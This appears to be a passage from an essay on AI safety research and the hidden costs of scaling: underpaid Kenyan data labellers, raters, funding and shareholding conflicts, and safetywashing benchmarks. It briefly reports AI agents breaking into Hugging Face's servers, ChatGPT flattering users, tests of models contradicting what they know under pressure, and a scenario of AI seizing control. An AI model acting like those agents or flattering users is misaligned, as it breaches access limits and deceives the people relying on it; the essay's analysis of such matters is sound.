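The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the result depends partly on whom a company hires and what it tells them to prefer. Karen (2026), in *AISW #105*, interviewed Joan Kinyua, a former data worker and the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. Kinyua gave examples of tasks that clashed with Kenyan ways of understanding a situation.

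Developers also pay people to read and label violent and abusive text. The labelled examples are used to train filters, which can remove such text from training data or block a model's answers. This work is separate from RLHF, though people often confuse the two.

### The Kenyan contracts

The best-known evidence about data workers comes from a Time article, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It reported that OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company, in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to detect such content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

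Perrigo reviewed payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed much of what they told him.

| Subject | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

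A worker labelling 250 passages a shift had a little over two minutes for each one, and some ran to more than 1,000 words. Sama's lower figure would have given her nearly eight minutes. By the workers' account, the most junior labellers took home less after tax, even with a bonus for explicit material, than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child.

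OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its buildings, benefits and managers. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

The contracts were worth about $200,000, or 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Raising take-home pay from $1.40 to $15 an hour for all those hours would have cost about $218,000 more, before tax. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared. It could have afforded far better pay, so the low wages resulted from how the companies bought the labour, not from what the filter had to cost.

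Sama ended the work early, in February 2022, after OpenAI asked it to also collect images, some in illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that they had objected because the work was a way to provide for their families. His objection is a fair argument against simply stopping such work, but it doesn't justify the wage.

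### Pay, contracts and health since 2023

Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media, in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that underpaid Kenyan workers still do the labour behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots.

Pay for data work now varies widely. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI, started American raters at $16 an hour. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, said soon afterwards that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average.

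Many platforms pay data workers by the task, which makes the hourly rate hard to see. Suppose a platform pays $1 for a task that it expects to take ten minutes. A worker appears to earn $6 an hour. If reading instructions and waiting for work double the time, she earns $3, and if the platform also rejects a third of her tasks without paying, she earns $2.

Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, writes that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays this way and treats workers as independent contractors. She also cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries.

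An intermediary's staff can lose their jobs when a client leaves, without being told why. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its engagement there. The workers had trained Meta's AI systems, including those in its camera glasses, and one told Arends that they were being punished because a Swedish newspaper had revealed the intimate footage the glasses captured. Little of this was safety work, but safety projects also rely on such insecure jobs.

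The evidence on health comes mostly from interviews. For a 2025 report, the labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Kenya, Ghana, Colombia and the Philippines, and documented more than 60 cases of serious mental harm, such as depression and post-traumatic stress. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such harm is among data workers as a whole. But there are too many cases to dismiss Perrigo's four witnesses as unlucky.

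Workers have organised in response. In May 2023, 150 African workers voted to form a content moderators' union, and that July four people who had worked on the ChatGPT project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate outsourcing, as Perrigo later reported. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists demands that seven African labour groups took to the International Labour Conference in June 2026. The groups wanted employee status, pay for all hours worked, and the right to settle disputes in the country where the work is done.

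According to Radio Generation's *data annotation news*, Kenya has proposed that AI companies and outsourcing firms meet local standards for workers' safety and fair treatment. A national rule would cover the intermediaries that AI companies now use to avoid responsibility, but those companies could respond by moving the work to another country, which is a good argument for an international convention.

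### Why this concerns safety researchers

Safety researchers invented RLHF and design the filters, so their methods create some of the demand for data work. They are therefore more closely connected to that work than a physicist is to the factory that made their laptop, and the physicist is not usually to blame for conditions there.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the raters' work serves safety. Raters also make models better at coding or more pleasant to talk to, and companies adopted RLHF commercially partly because it did these things well. Companies would need labelled images for self-driving cars and smart glasses even if there were no safety researchers.

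The filter that the Kenyan workers helped to build was a safety measure. It spared ChatGPT's users, more than a million within a week of its release, from text that three dozen people had to read. That benefit is as strong a reason to pay those people properly and limit their exposure as it is to build the filter. Researchers who design filters can help limit the exposure, for example by asking people to label only the passages that an early version of the filter classifies with low confidence.

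The safety field has done little work on data workers, and neither edition of Bengio's report has a section on them. Safety researchers reply by pointing to three real changes: models can do some of the rating, experts are replacing low-paid workers, and researchers now study the wellbeing of people who test models.

### Replacing low-paid raters with models or experts

In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model supplies much of the feedback itself. They gave the model 16 short principles. It answered prompts that people had designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers using the principles, and rewrote them. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replaced human rankings of harmfulness.

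Bai and colleagues therefore needed no human labels to identify harmful outputs, which removes one of the worst parts of data workers' jobs. But people had written more than 42,000 of the prompts used to provoke such outputs. People also made 135,296 comparisons of how helpful answers were, while the model made 182,831 comparisons of how harmless they were, so about 43 per cent of the comparisons still came from people. Crowdworkers then judged the finished models.

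Anthropic still uses a constitution, but its models also depend on human raters. In a document published with Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic states that it uses workers from outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests, but people write many of those tasks.

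Model-written feedback has probably reduced the human work needed for each judgement without ending the demand for paid raters. Data companies should have lost business if models had largely replaced raters, but Reuters reported that Surge AI, which supplies them, took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI $870 million. (Given these figures, a market forecast cited by Arends, of $1.2 billion for the whole industry that year, looks much too low.)

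It also changes who decides what a good answer is. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution. A critic could say the company has replaced a labour problem with a concentration problem. However, raters never had much independence, since they followed the company's instructions, and a published constitution at least lets outsiders read the instructions.

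Experts have also taken over some of the rating, because models now answer questions that most people cannot mark. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would increase its team of specialist tutors tenfold. A change like this raises average pay without raising anyone's wages. If a company replaces its 90 workers on $2 an hour with ten doctors on $85, the average rises from $2 to $85, but the 90 have lost their jobs. Koebler and Arends also described low-paid Kenyan workers in 2026, well after the shift to experts had begun.

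### The wellbeing of people who test models

Red-teamers attack a model to find out how it fails. They may have to write requests for child abuse material, or pretend to be suicidal, and then read the model's replies. Unlike labellers, they have to imagine the harm before reading about it.

Safety researchers have paid some attention to the welfare of data workers. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 red-team attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. They warned the workers about the content, encouraged them to choose only topics they could tolerate, and asked afterwards how they felt. The workers mostly enjoyed the work. This result does not carry over to the Sama workers, who did not choose the passages they read and had a quota.

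*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, treats red-teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety. It looks for protections in other jobs that expose people to distress or require them to play disturbing roles, such as acting, therapy, conflict photography and content moderation. An actor, for instance, may have a routine for leaving a role behind after a performance. The paper appeared at FAccT, one of the two ethics conferences, so while it is evidence that someone is studying the problem, it is weaker evidence that the safety field is.

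Such protections also take working time. Sama offered counselling, but workers said pressure to be productive kept them from using it. A developer that wanted red-teamers and labellers to recover between tasks would have to pay its contractors for those hours and check that the workers got that time.

### What developers disclose about raters

Some papers describe the workers who produced their data in some detail. Ouyang and colleagues named the two companies they hired through and reported the contractors' nationalities, most commonly Filipino and Bangladeshi. Most of the contractors who answered a survey agreed that their pay was fair, but the paper gives no hourly rate. Ganguli and colleagues described their red-teamers' age, education and ethnicity.

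Companies usually disclose less about finished products. In 2023 Stanford researchers scored ten leading developers on how much they disclosed about their models. The developers earned only 17 per cent of the available points on data labour, which covered wages, location and protections. In its document on Claude 4, Anthropic says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but it does not give the wages, so readers cannot judge whether they are fair.

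Disclosing this would take little effort. A table with four entries would be enough to show how many people rated a paper's data, in which countries, for how many hours and at what median take-home pay. Safety researchers who report their chip use to the nearest hour have no technical reason to omit these details.

### Where AI researchers and safety researchers work

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010.

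The latest figures suggest that the movement of researchers into companies has stopped growing. In the United States and Canada, 62.75 per cent of new AI doctorates went to industry in 2024 and 31.59 per cent to academia, according to Stanford HAI. The accompanying summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that new doctorates rose 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, that industry's share stayed flat, and that all the growth went to academia. These claims seem inconsistent, because if industry's share had stayed flat, the number going to industry would also have risen 22 per cent. Companies still hire about twice as many new doctorates as universities do. They also still dominate model development, with over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025 attributed to industry in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

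Safety researchers are much less concentrated. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online forum post, estimates the full-time staff of each organisation it lists. It counts about 600 people in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work.

| Employer | Technical staff | Non-technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
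| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| British AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Whole field | 604 | 500 |

The four companies employ 90 of the technical staff (15 per cent) and 110 of all the staff (10 per cent). The post's figures are intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and several readers thought the company figures were too low. The non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute, so this count of the safety field includes some of the field's critics.

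Mint gives a larger figure for the companies. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public profiles and found 373 people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The 373 make up about 3 per cent of the four companies' staff. Glass.ai counted broadly, including security work, temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low and declined to supply their own.

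Replacing the post's figures for these companies with Glass.ai's count of 373 people raises the companies' share of the field from 10 to about 28 per cent, though combining the two sources gives only a rough range. On either estimate, most safety researchers work outside these companies, so the claim that researchers are gathering in a few companies is true of AI researchers in general but only partly true of safety researchers.

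### What outside researchers cannot check

The companies are more important than one would conclude from the numbers alone, because researchers at the leading companies can do experiments that nobody else can. Studying how a model represents a lie requires its weights, which the leading companies keep private, so customers see only the model's answers. A researcher who wants to know whether a change in training makes a model more honest has to train it with and without the change, and may want to test it before release.

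Compute is just as hard to get. A university with 100 chips of the kind Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 would need about 35 years to repeat that training run. Academics can study smaller models, or larger ones whose weights a developer has released, and much good safety research uses them, but researchers then have to guess whether the findings hold for the systems that most people use. Company salaries also attract researchers, but the access alone would be enough to draw many of them.

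OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to the United Nations University. Outsiders need to know how many chips ran, and for how long, to estimate the electricity used in a training run. They have even less information about how many hours of human rating went into a model, since OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies. Employees are therefore best placed to measure the resources and labour that scaling uses, but their employers decide what they may publish.

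AI companies sometimes invite outside researchers in. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July 2026, and that OpenAI afterwards gave researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, six days of access at its offices. METR published a detailed report, but OpenAI chose the visitors and set the length of the visit.

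Informal contact is also risky for employees. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports the company's account that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the evidence is inside the company.

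OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit outside assessors more regularly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that OpenAI said on 9 October it was still finalising the contracts. Those contracts could give assessors the right to see records of chip-hours, electricity and raters' pay as well as the models, and to publish their findings without the company's approval.

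## Whether employers, funders and shareholdings shape the research agenda

Critics who think safety researchers do little work on the costs of scaling often blame economic interests. The companies that employ some of these researchers gain from scaling, as do some of the others' funders. These interests can affect who gets hired, which projects get money, who gets access to models and what researchers may publish, even if every researcher believes in their work.

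### How interests can steer research without bad faith

If 50 graduates want to study model behaviour and 50 want to study electricity and supply chains, but employers offer 40 jobs in the first subject and five in the second, the field will have eight behaviour researchers for every one who studies costs, without any of the graduates changing their mind. Employers also tend to recruit from among people they already know. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice as many as came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

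Grants have a similar effect, because a researcher who needs a salary next year has good reason to propose projects like those a funder paid for this year. Funders can set the topic even when they invite disagreement. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so an essay on data centres' water use would probably have been off topic.

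Researchers' access to models also makes it easier to study their behaviour. Any paying customer can ask a company's model thousands of questions, but can't see how much electricity the data centre uses or how much the raters are paid. Some academics get closer access through partnerships with companies, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) write in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that these partnerships typically require the company's approval before publication.

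Companies can also stop or soften their own employees' papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) notes that leaked documents show Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". In late 2020, Google managers asked Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs of scaling, or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed. The case shows that a company will act on its commercial interest, but Gebru worked on ethics rather than safety, so it doesn't show that safety researchers have met the same obstacle.

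### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which promised in 1954 to support research on smoking and health. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Much of the money went to basic cancer research, a lot of which was good, but it occupied scientists who might otherwise have studied cigarettes. Similarly, sound research on model behaviour could leave fewer people to study the resource and concentration costs of scaling.

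Historians know what tobacco companies intended from internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents from technology companies and do not claim that these companies mean to distort research. They think funding influences people whether or not anyone intends it, partly because researchers who spend years around a funder come to share its view of what the problems are.

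To measure how common such funding was, they looked up computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. Counting student funding and past jobs, including internships, raised the number to 32 (97 per cent). They could not trace the funding of another 16 ethics professors. If none of those 16 had any such ties, the share would be 32 of 49 (65 per cent).

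These numbers show that most of the professors had received company money, but not that the money changed their work, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote about. In their tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money. That is also 58 per cent, so the companies do not seem to have singled out people who worked on ethics.

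The study also covers the critics' own field. Google sponsored the ethics conference FAccT in each of its first three years. If company money disqualified a field, it would disqualify much of ethics research as well as safety research. But FAccT published *Stochastic Parrots* in 2021, so sponsorship does not always prevent criticism of the sponsor.

### Shared beliefs as another explanation

Safety researchers might concentrate on model behaviour because of what they believe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how those beliefs spread. They describe a community that draws on effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group,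 reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each step she meets people who already think the main danger comes from what a model might do.

If belief explains the field's priorities, they could stay the same even if every researcher sold their shares. The history gives this explanation some support. Transformer notes that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems about model behaviour, appeared five years before Anthropic was founded, although several of its authors already worked at Google or OpenAI.

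Still, funding determines which beliefs have institutions behind them. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grant-making body linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to organisations that shared this outlook. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic. The same fortune therefore briefly funded both safety research and a company that scaled AI. FTX then collapsed, and its stake in Anthropic went to repay its customers. The fund closed too, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still thriving, so its beliefs did not depend on that one source of money.

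### What safety staff own

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Less than two weeks later, the company offered current and former employees a chance to sell up to $6 billion of their shares. By June its valuation was $965 billion and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). In September, observers still expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to list before the end of the year.

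No public record shows how much of Anthropic its safety researchers own, but at the June valuation even 0.001 per cent of the company was worth $9.65 million. If news of a long pause in training cut the company's value by a tenth, anyone with a holding that size would lose $965,000.

The founders own far more, and some of them are safety researchers. Dario Amodei was first author of *Concrete Problems* and helped invent RLHF. Forbes estimated that each of the seven founders held about 1.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth about $17 billion at the June valuation. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, or about $97 billion in total at that valuation if their holdings had not shrunk. The pledges greatly reduce what they stand to gain personally, but people who plan to give their shares to good causes still have a reason to want the shares to rise.

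### Whether the main funder owns part of Anthropic

Some critics, including people who think the field ignores physical limits on scaling, say that Open Philanthropy holds a significant stake in Anthropic. They seem to confuse the organisation with its main donor.

Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. The couple work with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which researches and recommends grants. The donors can also rule out subjects. For example, Good Ventures at one time declined to support work on the moral status of AI systems, but later became willing to fund it.

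When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Moskovitz among the investors, but not Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds safety research, led the round. So the documented stake belongs to a donor, not to his grant-making organisation. The critics' main point still holds, because a donor who can rule out subjects can influence research whether or not his organisation owns any shares. An investor could give the shares to a charity and no longer profit personally, but the charity would have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

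The funder's own disclosures do not settle the matter. The public summary of Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy covers its staff but does not mention Anthropic or what the donors own. Employees who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends and former employers who might create a conflict, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then require them to tell whoever approves the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

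Open Philanthropy's personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to document. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its grant page that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI.

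Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said his organisation had less of a personal stake than others. The critics' description fits the OpenAI Foundation much better. The foundation received about 26 per cent of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, so its wealth depends largely on one AI company. It uses that wealth to fund work on making society resilient to AI, which is one of its main areas.

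### Money that has not yet arrived

Stock market listings could spread this conflict to much more of the field. Coefficient Giving was already on course to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Smith cites an estimate that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $37 billion. Only part of it would go to AI safety, but The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that safety groups would be waiting for money that comes from the success of the companies they examine.

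Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit that owns no shares could still hope for donations from shareholders.

The nonprofits have different rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR refuses money from AI companies, from their executives, and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI company employees when the publication Transformer looked into this in March 2026.

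*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that many individual donors will make similar choices because they share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic. It also lists things that could weaken the effect, such as government institutes and foundations outside effective altruism. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving conceded that it held a large share of the field's funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

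Holly Elmore of PauseAI has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone can't prove that, since Coefficient Giving might think that protests do little good. Better evidence would come from comparing its grants to groups that criticise Anthropic with its grants to similar groups that criticise other companies.

### Whether company researchers choose different topics

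If interests shape research, company and university researchers should write about different things. Strauss and colleagues tested this with papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, and a language model classified 1,178 of them as about safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution with a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors.

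Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, such as medicine, misinformation and false answers. About 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. They conclude that companies severely neglect the risks that appear once people use a model.

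Their table gives paper counts, which are easier to compare as shares of each group's total (1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities).

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Audits and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| False answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

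The results are mixed. Companies published much less than universities on misinformation, which could embarrass them. But they wrote about manipulation and outside audits roughly as often as universities did, though these topics could also be embarrassing or expensive. Companies wrote twice as often about false answers, which they have a commercial reason to study because customers complain about them. The gap in medicine probably has an innocent explanation, since several of the universities have medical schools and only 26 per cent of the medical papers were about safety.

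Some of the counts are very small. The company figure for persuasion, flattery and addiction comes from about six papers, so two or three more would noticeably change it. Three of the six universities are also among the four where Abdalla and Abdalla found so much company funding. If that money influences professors, comparing companies with universities would understate its effect.

None of the eight areas in the study by Strauss and colleagues covers electricity, water, data workers or market power, which is its main weakness as evidence about the costs of scaling. The study found evidence that employers affect some choices of topic, and it is reasonable to suspect that they affect others, but it did not measure whether company researchers write less than academics about these costs. Strauss and colleagues also name two causes for the pattern they found, commercial incentives and a belief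 in existential risk, and counts of papers cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Safety research that improves the product

A company has no commercial reason to study the water its data centres use unless a regulator or a neighbour objects, but it has a strong one to study how its models behave. RLHF, for example, turned models that only continued a text into assistants people would pay for. Strauss and colleagues say applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Their data understate this because they leave out the 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

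Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models on safety, measure anything besides general ability. If more capable models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can train a larger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They weighted the benchmarks to bring out the differences between the models as much as possible. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

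In an invented example with five models, the lowest scorer on each test gets rank 1 and the highest gets rank 5.

| Model | Capability | Factual quiz | Refusing to flatter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks. For the quiz, the two ranks differ only for D and E, by one each, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. For flattery, the differences are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, so *S* is 36 and the correlation is −0.8. A company could expect a better quiz score just by building a more capable model, but it would have to do something else to reduce flattery.

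Ren and colleagues found both patterns in real benchmarks. They also compared the safety scores with training compute, and reported all correlations as percentages.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Giving answers people like (MT-Bench) | 79% | 80% |
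| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% | 34% |
| Behaving ethically in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% | −32% |
| Not flattering the user | −67% | −67% |

For comparison, American students' scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics tests correlate at about 82 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore regard the benchmarks at the top of the table as little different from tests of general ability. The link with compute matters most for the dispute about costs because, if a company counts higher TruthfulQA scores as safety, buying more chips looks like safety work, and a critic who wants less scaling seems to be asking for less safety.

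A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation only means that readers can't tell from the score whether the company did any separate work on safety. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Later evidence fits their distinction between knowledge and behaviour. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states as true. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings, and said the ratings had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

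Ren and most of the other researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, the safety field's largest funder. The most detailed evidence that companies could pass off ordinary progress as safety therefore came from inside the field, with that funder's support. This would be surprising if Open Philanthropy protected AI companies from criticism.

### What self-interest predicts and what happened

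| If self-interest decides what people study or do | What happened |
|---|---|
| People outside AI companies study resource costs much more | Most experts in the Delphi study were outside them, yet only 34 of 272 knew about environmental harm |
| Companies avoid topics that could embarrass them | They write less about misinformation, but as much about manipulation |
| Companies favour safety research that improves products | Alignment and testing lead their published safety work |
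| Safety researchers avoid the subject of concentrated power | They write about it, though mostly about future coups |
| Companies drop promises that would slow them down | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
| Staff protect the value of their shares | At least one was ready to lose his |

The Delphi result is the strongest evidence against self-interest as the main cause. If working for an AI company were what kept people from studying electricity and water, a panel made up almost entirely of outsiders should have known much more about them. Grants might still explain part of the gap, since some panelists may have depended on the same few funders, but differences in training are a simpler explanation.

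Anthropic's change of policy is the best recent evidence for the critics. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable, and since 2023 had committed the company to pause if those safeguards fell behind. The version announced on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned dangerous abilities, not resource costs, but it was one of the few promises by an AI company that could have paused scaling.

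Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. The announcement came within weeks of the $380 billion valuation and the share sale. That timing is suspicious, but Anthropic raises money so often that almost any date would have been close to a fundraising. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, the rivals may build the same dangerous system a few months later and with less care. That could be true even though it suits Anthropic, but it is a better argument for a rule that binds every company than for having no rule.

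Some staff have acted against their financial interests. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose shares that he valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it, so he did not have to give them up, but he could not have known that when he decided. His case refutes the idea that shares determine what every safety researcher says, though even a dozen such cases wouldn't show how the hundreds of people who stayed would have acted.

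Amodei's call in September 2026 for developers to coordinate on a slower pace is weaker evidence of independence. A slower pace would cost Anthropic some revenue, but a rival trying to catch up might lose even more. The proposal can serve both the public and the company, so its effect on Anthropic's profits does not show why he made it.

### Why an interest is a reason to check

Google's objection to *Stochastic Parrots* shows why it is a mistake to dismiss an argument because of who employs the person making it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2020 that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient. Google had an obvious reason to say so, and it had just tried to stop the paper. But Dean had a point, because the paper's 284-tonne estimate was far too high.

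Outsiders could not have corrected the number on their own, because Google had the records. They would also have been unwise to take Google's word for it without seeing the details. Google researchers later published their calculations, so others could check them.

Companies also use funding to discredit their critics. Google once dismissed criticism from the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, helped to fund the group. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this as a sign that Google accepts their general view of funding. But Oracle's funding did not show that the criticism was wrong.

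How much checking a claim needs depends on whether outsiders can test it. Anyone can read and answer Karnofsky's case against a pause that binds only one company, and his marriage and employer don't affect its logic. But only the company has the records needed to check a statement that its safeguards are adequate or that it pays its raters fairly. When the person making such a statement has a financial interest in the company, readers have good reason to withhold belief until someone without one has seen the records.

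## Replies about priorities, distraction and the division of work

Safety researchers may have chosen the right subjects even if employers and funders influence what they study. Safety advocates give several reasons for thinking so. In most cases, they concede that the field does little work on the costs of scaling but deny that its priorities are wrong.

### Severity

One reply is that extinction would be far worse than anything a data centre does to its neighbours. The argument runs:

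1. Advanced AI might kill everyone, or permanently take control away from people.
2. Research can make this less likely.
3. People should choose work by multiplying how bad a harm would be by how much they could reduce its chance.
4. Extinction is so bad that even a tiny reduction in its chance is worth more than removing the resource costs of scaling.
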